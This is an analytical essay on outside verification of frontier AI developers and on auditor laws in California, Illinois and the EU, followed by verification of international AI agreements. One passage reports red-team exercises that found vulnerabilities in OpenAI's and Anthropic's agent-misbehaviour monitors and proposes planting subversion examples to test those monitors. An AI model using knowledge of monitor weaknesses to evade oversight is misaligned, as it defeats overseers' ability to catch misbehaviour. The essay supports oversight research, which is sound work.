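Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that METR is not really independent of Anthropic. They point out that METR came out of the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic has close ties.

METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with such staff. AI companies also give METR free use of their models. METR has acknowledged that this free use, together with its need for access to unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

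The financial part of this worry is fairly weak. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. With that much money, it could buy a great deal of computing power if a company stopped providing it for free. Access to models is a bigger problem, because METR can't buy an unreleased model from anyone else, and Anthropic can choose not to renew the arrangement.

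Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and founded a firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. A rule against any such connection would exclude most of the people who could do the job. Mixing evaluators with different backgrounds and having someone other than Anthropic choose them would be more practical.

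Anthropic's search for more evaluators may help with the first of these. The company is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face, which presumably has a strong interest in the subject after its experience in July. But Hugging Face has been bought by Nvidia, which makes its money by selling chips to AI developers, so choosing Hugging Face would create a different conflict of interest.

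### Six people in a very large bank

Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to bank supervision, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's six outside researchers will have as many documents to read as its employees do, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He has seen auditors of large computer systems find real problems in the areas they had time to reach,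 but he doubts that one can infer much about the other areas from those findings.

Apollo's team of six at OpenAI can't audit the whole company, but it will have much more time than outsiders had before. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had 18 person-days on site between them. Apollo's team will have about 480 over four months, if each member works 20 days a month. That is nearly 27 times as many, and enough to examine a few claims properly, provided that the team doesn't try to read everything.

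Anthropic's control over the arrangement weakens the comparison more than the number of people does. A bank does not choose its examiners, cannot limit them to approved employees and cannot make them leave. Anthropic selected METR, wrote the categories for redaction and can end the arrangement. METR could protest publicly if that happened, and the embarrassment would deter Anthropic somewhat, though least when the company had something worse to hide.

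Bank examiners can also act on what they find, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts. Kokotajlo thinks that only a law requiring outside evaluation, and setting how extensive it must be, would correct the imbalance.

### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

Critics of OpenAI's agreements mostly compare them with Altman's pledge in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. An actual employee could do both without asking. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

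METR's task is narrower than the one it proposed in October, which was a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally by researchers with an employee's access to code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access. In November it agreed to less than that, and called the arrangement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

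OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says OpenAI is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that matter most for the claims under assessment. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

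The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, but that alone doesn't make it bad. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published summary, while Apollo can now publish findings that OpenAI dislikes and explain what OpenAI withheld from it. Mowshowitz, one of the critics, also calls the four assessors good choices and is glad the work is happening.

He is mainly concerned about which promise OpenAI means to keep. The company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits it to much less than the pledge does, so if OpenAI treats the accord as the standard, the agreements already meet it and the company need not go further. The follow-on assessment that OpenAI and Transluce hope to do in early 2027 will be an early sign of whether it will. They intend the assessment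 to last about eight weeks, two weeks longer than the first, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

### The three dismissals

Before the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been closely involved with the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

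All three have since criticised the agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Korbak calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already publicly promised that access.

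The recently fired employees have reason to think badly of OpenAI, but they also know more about these negotiations than almost anyone else who is free to talk. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing what the employees shared. OpenAI may have been entitled to fire them if they broke a reasonable confidentiality rule.

However, the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who was right. Anyone at OpenAI who now wonders how frank to be with an assessor knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over something similar. The list of approved employees might reduce this fear a little, since the people on it have explicit permission to talk. But that permission doesn't protect them from being punished for what they say, and it doesn't help employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI could help by publishing a rule about what employees may tell assessors and promising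 not to punish anyone who follows it.

### The first reports

Since its team moved into Anthropic, METR has published reviews of two chapters in the company's August risk report. The first, from 20 October, covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the second, from 5 November, covers the risks of automating AI research. METR calls both external reviews and doesn't mention the embedded team in its announcements. The first review came out five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, so METR probably did much of that work under the older terms.

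A smaller exercise at OpenAI bears more directly on the assessments that followed. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. In March, a single METR employee had successfully attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring, also over three weeks.

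These exercises partly answer Krell, because one or two people with a narrow task and permission to attack a system found real faults in under a month. They are also a warning for Apollo and METR, whose assessments at OpenAI will rely partly on the company's monitoring records. If OpenAI collected those records before it fixed the vulnerabilities, they may omit misbehaviour. Apollo could test this by planting examples of subversion and counting how many the monitors catch, which would give it the estimate it needs for its third claim.

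Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. If its four-month period began when OpenAI announced the agreements, it will end in mid-March 2027. Transluce's first assessment is due to last six weeks. Transluce can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

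## Verifiers in the AI laws of California, Illinois and the European Union

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can send them home again. A legislature can make outside verification compulsory, but it then has to decide who may act as a verifier, who picks one for a particular developer, and what happens to a verifier who does the job badly. California, Illinois and the European Union have answered these questions differently:

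| Law | Must a developer have an outside verifier? | Who approves the verifier? | Who chooses the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | A state agency, if the verifier wants an official title | The developer |
| Illinois | Yes, every year, if the developer is large | Nobody | The developer |
| EU, high-risk uses of AI | Only for some uses | A national authority | Usually the developer |
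| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, with exceptions, if the developer signed a code of practice | Nobody | The developer |

The developer normally pays as well, so none of these laws cuts the financial tie that did so much damage in Gujarat.

### Regulatory markets

One theory of how private verifiers could serve public ends comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Legislatures are bad at turning broad aims into technical requirements. If they leave the details to industry bodies, private people end up deciding questions of value, such as how much danger is acceptable in exchange for faster progress. Their solution has three steps:

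1. The government sets an outcome. This could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve the outcome. The government licenses those whose methods work and audits them afterwards.
3. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.

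These private regulators would have more power than an ordinary auditor, since they could write rules for their clients and penalise violations. They could also build new tools, such as an AI that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build such tools, but that competition would give private regulators a reason to. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would let those countries share its services without first agreeing on a single law.

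### Choosing the easiest verifier

A company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. The first version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), answers that regulators would compete on things like cost rather than quality, because each would have to achieve the outcome the government requires to keep its licence.

This answer works only if the government can observe the outcome. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will notice fairly soon. But if the outcome is that nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon, a careful regulator and a careless one would probably both have perfect records until the first disaster.

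*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could reward careful regulators. In the model, a regulator decides whether to spend money on good detection methods. Developers see the decision, then choose whether to take safety precautions. In the interesting case, developers behave safely only when the regulator is careful.

A simplified version shows why the form of payment matters. Suppose being careful costs a regulator 1 unit more than being careless, a careless regulator never detects anything, and the government later discovers half of the unsafe developers that a regulator missed. The regulator's profit from each developer is then:

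| What the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| 3 units, always | 2 | 3 |
| 3 units for catching an unsafe developer | −1 | 0 |
| 3 units, unless it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe developer | 2 | 1.5 |

The third row is surprising because a careful regulator never collects the bounty for catching unsafe developers. Developers who face such a regulator behave well, so it has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend the fourth arrangement, which they call "vigilant incentives".

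The fourth arrangement also needs a competent government. A careless regulator in this example earns 3 × (1 − q), where q is the share of misses that the government discovers. A regulator therefore earns more by being careful only if q is more than a third. A government that can't find a third of the misses would have to pay more or accept careless regulators. Bova and colleagues likewise stress that the government must keep watching the AI market itself.

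The model is also more optimistic than reality in one respect. It matches developers with regulators, so a developer can't seek out a careless one.

Other safeguards concern the regulators' staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many of the necessary experts would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. It suggests requiring them to sell the shares, barring people who recently worked in the industry from regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. The cap might be hard to meet because few people can do this work.

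### California approves verifiers but doesn't require them

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates the title of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. The state's Government Operations Agency awards the title, so the title is a form of accreditation.

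By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide how auditors can apply and what they must show. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess, but can decide how strictly to apply these criteria. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

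An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must not rely on the company for its operations or management, or let the company control its conclusions. These are decent rules, but an IVO may still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These procedures must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Every designated IVO must also report each year on its methods and any changes in funding that affect its independence.

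California's framework resembles a regulatory market but isn't one, because the state has set no outcome for the IVOs to achieve and developers don't have to hire an IVO. The office of the law's sponsor, Senator McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency has another year to write the criteria and no deadline for designating IVOs.

A developer gains little by volunteering for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer whose model helped a thief empty a customer's bank account could cite its audit in court and still lose. The customer could presumably cite the audit too, if the audit had warned of the flaw. On its face, this provision applies to any audit that follows such a standard, whether or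 not an IVO performed it, so the official IVO title may be useful mainly for marketing.

### The drafts promised developers more

Many descriptions of SB 813 refer to versions that never became law. The March 2025 draft would have had California's attorney general designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by the certified model.

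A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. By January 2026, the bill no longer contained the presumption and instructed a new state commission to designate the verifiers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, the summer's version still had the commission and also provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law includes neither the commission nor these audits.

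Removing the immunity was probably wise. If a certificate could defeat a billion-dollar lawsuit, developers would have a strong incentive to choose the verifier most likely to certify them. But the change also removed their main reason to hire a verifier. A law could avoid this dilemma by requiring audits, as Illinois does, instead of rewarding developers for having them.

### A register of auditors

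AB 1405, which became law on the same day, covers more auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 unless they are on a public register. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

Under this definition, an auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its legally required safety procedures would need to register, but a laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon probably wouldn't, unless the test was part of such a check. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether the system itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability, but legislators shifted the focus to the company's procedures.

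To register, auditors must provide contact details, the laws they audit against, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that explains why their methods should be considered accurate. They can redact trade secrets from the procedure. Registration doesn't test their competence, and the register must include a disclaimer that the state doesn't endorse them.

The rules on conflicts are more specific than those in SB 813:

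- An auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- It can't audit its own work, including any system or control that it helped to design or operate.
- It can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
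- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.

The second rule would seem to prevent Goodfire from auditing the fixes it helps OpenAI make, if the law covered such an audit. The fourth rule is weaker than in a 2025 draft, which would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. The enacted law lets auditors start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as they finish the audit.

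Auditors must give the company a report that describes the audit's limits, including anything in its scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. This is a good rule for partial audits, but the company doesn't have to publish the report, so outsiders may never learn about the gaps.

The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct by an auditor. It can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law also protects the auditor's employees who report a violation.

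Registered auditors may not have much to do at present. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, which analysed a 2025 draft, described the register as preparation in case the state later required such audits. The agency estimated that running the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Annual fees could approach, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. That might force a small nonprofit to close, though a large accounting firm could easily afford it.

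### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires the largest developers to have outside audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says neither California nor New York requires independent audits of such developers, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires one.

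The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company below the revenue threshold that has trained such a model would have to publish some information about it but wouldn't need an audit.

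The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is a public document explaining how the developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must cover even models that only the developer's own staff use, which is a strength.

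But each developer sets its own thresholds. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that scores above 80% on a test of dangerous biology. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and acted on the score, but the developer can pass the audit even if 80% is far too high.

The audit also doesn't clearly cover the duty to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in another part of the Act. Yet the Act lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead only if that law requires independent audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment.

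### Who the Illinois auditor is, and what the public sees

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs demonstrated competence and experience of employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't need accreditation. It can keep the same client for any number of years, and staff can move between the two without a waiting period.

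The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and the phrase could be difficult to interpret. Accenture helps sell Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it stands to lose money if Anthropic does badly, but a court might decide that the phrase means only owning shares.

Auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies away. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies of the evidence may find it hard to defend a critical finding later.

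The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the auditors, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. New York City's hiring law also requires publication, but employers can avoid it by claiming the law doesn't apply to them. AI developers would find that harder because coverage depends on revenue and computing power, which are harder to dispute, and because there are only a handful of companies to watch.

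The developer makes the redactions, though, and has to describe and justify them only as far as secrecy allows. It sends the state the redacted version too, and the Act also lets it redact the report if officials ask for it. Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act gives officials no simple right to demand one.

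A developer that fails to have an audit, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so deterrence will have to come mostly from embarrassment. The Act provides no penalty for an auditor who signs a bad report.

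### Europe's chain of approval

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has a more elaborate system for AI that it classes as high-risk. It builds on the way the EU already regulates products such as medical devices and lifts. As adopted in 2024, the chain works as follows:

1. Each member state names a notifying authority, which can't sell assessments or commercial advice itself.
2. A testing company that wants to assess AI systems normally asks its national accreditation body for a certificate of competence and independence. It can also offer the authority other evidence.
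3. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object, or two months if the company has no accreditation certificate. After that, the company is a "notified body".
4. A developer applies to a notified body, which examines the developer's quality management and the technical documents for its system. If both meet the Act's requirements, it issues a certificate.
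5. The developer declares that its system complies with the Act and puts the CE mark on it.

A notified body has to be independent of the developer and of the developer's competitors, and it can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The developer can usually choose any notified body, but it can't apply to two at once. A developer refused by one can apply to another, but notified bodies have to tell one another about the certificates they refuse.

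Under the Act, a notified body gets full access to the data used for training and testing, and it must run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and given reasons for its request. This makes white-box access a last resort, the opposite of what Casper and colleagues would advise.

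A certificate lasts up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and up to five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

### What developers can certify themselves

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In seven of them, the developer checks its own system and issues its own declaration, without review by a notified body. The seven areas are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

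The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Even there, a developer can assess its own system if it has fully applied EU-approved technical standards that cover the requirements. If those standards don't exist, or the developer has applied only some of them, a notified body must do the assessment. When the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

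The existing rules for products such as medical devices also apply to the AI in them. If a product already needs an outside assessment, any AI that is a safety component of it will be assessed too.

An employer in Paris could therefore rank job applicants with a tool that only its vendor has certified, while one in New York would need an outside auditor. The European check ought to be broader, since the vendor has to consider data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity as well as discrimination. But for hiring tools, the law gives outsiders no independent report. Developers can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as they document why.

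The Commission can extend the notified-body requirement to the other seven areas, but it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies. The shortage of auditors is therefore part of the reason for self-certification, though few companies will train auditors for work that the law doesn't require.

None of these checks is compulsory yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

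### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for models like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers of such models must test them and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

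Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it looked early enough and couldn't find a suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

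The second exception is understandable, because an impossible requirement wouldn't make anyone safer. But the developer's terms affect whether its search succeeds. Good evaluators may well decline if it offers four days of access and a low fee, and insists on a veto over publication. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore ask what terms the developer offered as well as how long it advertised.

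The code's signatories also promise to give an adequate number of evaluators free post-release access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. Developers send the AI Office full reports on their models but have to publish only summaries, and only where these help people assess or reduce systemic risks.

If a developer's information is insufficient, or if the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on the evaluators' findings. It can demand access to the model through an interface, or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the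 company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The Act made these powers available from 2 August 2026.

In principle, this is the most independent verifier in the three jurisdictions, because the developer neither chooses nor pays it. Its quality will depend on whether the office can hire enough people who could earn much more working for a developer.

### Who audits the auditors?

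A case under European product law shows how state approval of verifiers can go wrong. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality management. The founder admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before inspections, which they knew about in advance. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies for medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. The AI Act requires periodic audits of quality management but doesn't mention surprise visits.

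The usual model for stricter oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom that their auditors had failed to stop. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the PCAOB and follow its standards. Its inspectors re-examine some of each firm's audits, every year for the biggest firms and at least every three years for the rest. The board can fine firms or bar them from these audits. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a levy.

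California's register has some of these parts. Auditors must register and keep the evidence behind each audit for 10 years, so an inspector could review it, and the agency can adopt professional standards. But the law doesn't require inspections. The agency may act when it receives a complaint, and New York City's experience suggests that few people will know enough to complain. Apart from the auditor, only the auditee is certain to see the report, and it is unlikely to complain that the auditor was too lenient.

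California treats licensed accountants as meeting AB 1405's rules on conflicts and reports if they follow their profession's rules on independence and competence. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them, rather than the agency that runs the register. Accountants have a long tradition of professional discipline, which AI auditors lack, but a body used to examining company accounts may struggle to judge whether an accountant overlooked a flaw in a model's safety tests.

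A PCAOB for AI would have the same difficulty at first. The PCAOB's inspectors can compare a financial audit with detailed standards, but Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier models. An AI board could start with simpler checks, such as repeating a sample of the auditors' tests or planting faults for the auditors to find.

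A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations and require large frontier developers to hire them for audits (DLA Piper, 2026). This would combine California's approval of verifiers with Illinois's duty to use one. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether such organisations would work.

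### False comfort

Some opponents of these laws argue that bad audits are worse than none. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee in July 2025 that AB 1405 was premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal's automated summary of the hearing. She warned that a register without such standards would lead to audits of doubtful quality and create distrust.

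The Chamber represents businesses that would rather not pay for audits, but its argument deserves an answer. Without standards, customers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, so they may trust both, and developers will have little reason to pay for the thorough one. A company might connect a model to its payment system because a registered auditor had approved the developer's procedures, when it would have been more cautious without an audit.

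AB 1405 could encourage this mistake. It requires registered auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the statement that the state doesn't endorse them has to appear on the agency's website, where fewer customers will look.

Waiting for good standards also has a drawback. Standards usually come from people who have tried to do the work and compared their results, so if nobody audits frontier developers until the standards are ready, there will be little experience to base them on. It would be better to start now and say how little an early audit can show. California already requires auditors to state what they couldn't examine, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Illinois requires developers to publish the report, but doesn't require the report to state the audit's limitations. Each state could fix this by adopting the other's requirement,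 publication in California and a statement of limitations in Illinois.

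## Layered verification of international AI agreements

A legislature can order a company to admit an auditor, but no one can order the United States or China to do so. If the two governments agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would have to let the other check its compliance, and each would fear that the other was cheating while it held back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Brundage co-authored, proposes six layers of verification for such agreements. The proposal draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. The research organisation RAND published it as a working paper, before formal peer review.

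Under an international agreement, the party being audited is a state, which can call on more accomplices than a company can. An auditor in Illinois can usually assume that the chipmaker isn't helping the developer cheat, but an inspector abroad may face a chipmaker, a data centre owner and a developer who all take orders from the same government.

### Four claims to check

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the job simply: find out where the AI chips are, how states use them and what the resulting models can do. Baker and colleagues divide it slightly differently. They consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which covers the training and mass deployment of leading models. Each state would declare its large collections of chips and what it does with them. The verifier would then check four claims:

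1. The declared work happened as described. For example, a model really came from the code and data the state named.
2. The declared work follows the rules. For example, the model passed the agreed safety tests.
3. The declared chips did no large undeclared work.
4. There are no large collections of undeclared chips.

If all four claims are true, there has been no large violation. But a state that wants to cheat will break whichever claim the verifier checks worst. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. The state will build the hidden data centre, so the scheme will catch the state about 30% of the time. Catching 95% of false declarations instead of 90% would not change that.

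A state might also do a little secret work in a declared data centre and some more in a small hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each claim at, say, half the overall limit.

### The six layers

A layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four claims, so each could in principle do the whole job alone.

| Layer | What it observes | What the verifier must trust | Readiness | What it can miss |
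|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data each chip runs | The chip's design, manufacture and protection from tampering | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Work on chips with hidden flaws |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps and the computers that analyse their logs | Needs new devices, and the best versions need redesigned hardware | Encrypted data, and traffic on links without a tap |
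| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | The sensors, and estimates of the chips' efficiency | Needs more research | Secret work that fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Employees' willingness and freedom to talk | Could start soon | A small, loyal group |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in employees' answers | That the right employees attend and can't all lie well | Could start soon | Good liars |
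| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked files | The intelligence agency's honesty and judgement | Already in use | Anything behind good counter-intelligence |

**Security features in chips** could give the verifier the clearest view. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved system software, which can sign a record of each job. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless its licence is regularly renewed, which would make it useless in a secret data centre. However, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken features like these. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's, despite its high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold.

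**Network taps** are separate devices that log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Software then compares this traffic with what the declared job should produce. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but tapping every link would mean modifying proprietary parts, some of which are in the same package as the chips.

**Analogue sensors** work together with a test in which trusted computers rerun random segments of the declared training to see whether they get roughly the same results. The verifier then asks whether the declared jobs account for all the time that the sensors show the chips were active:

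chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Suppose a state declares a training run of 10^25 operations on chips that can each do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. At 50% utilisation, the run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. If the sensors record 8 million, 2.4 million are unexplained.

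The state may have hidden a second run in that gap, or its engineers may have written inefficient code. At 35% utilisation, the declared run would have needed 7.9 million chip-hours, almost all of the total. But if the verifier always assumes 35%, a state that secretly achieves 50% has about 2.4 million chip-hours left for undeclared work.

**Whistleblower programmes** must work even where the state may be monitoring employees' computers and telephones. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the state to send relevant employees regularly to an office secured by the verifier. All visits would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Employees could also check declarations about their own work. An engineer could then report that the declared training code isn't the code he wrote, even if he doesn't know what his employer is hiding.

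Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models.

**Interviews** can also catch employees who don't mean to reveal anything. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them.

A state can gather **national intelligence** without the other state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other countries may be unable to check a claim based on a secret source.

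Baker and colleagues think that without much more research, states could probably get around the three hardware layers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that the international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that aren't yet good enough for governance. An agreement signed now would therefore rely mostly on people and intelligence agencies.

The longer-term outlook is better. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would also benefit AAL-4, the highest assurance level for company audits, which needs much of the same equipment.

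### Chips that nobody has declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, including the one by Baker and colleagues. They are fairly optimistic about monitoring known chips, because inspectors can always demand that a data centre shut down. They are also optimistic about tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make the essential parts. They think verification is most likely to fail at finding existing chips that a state has hidden.

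The difficulty depends on size, which they measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

- A site with **10,000 H100s** uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. Satellites can usually find it if nobody has tried to hide it.
- A site with **1,000** can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.
- A site with **100** fits in a 12-metre container.

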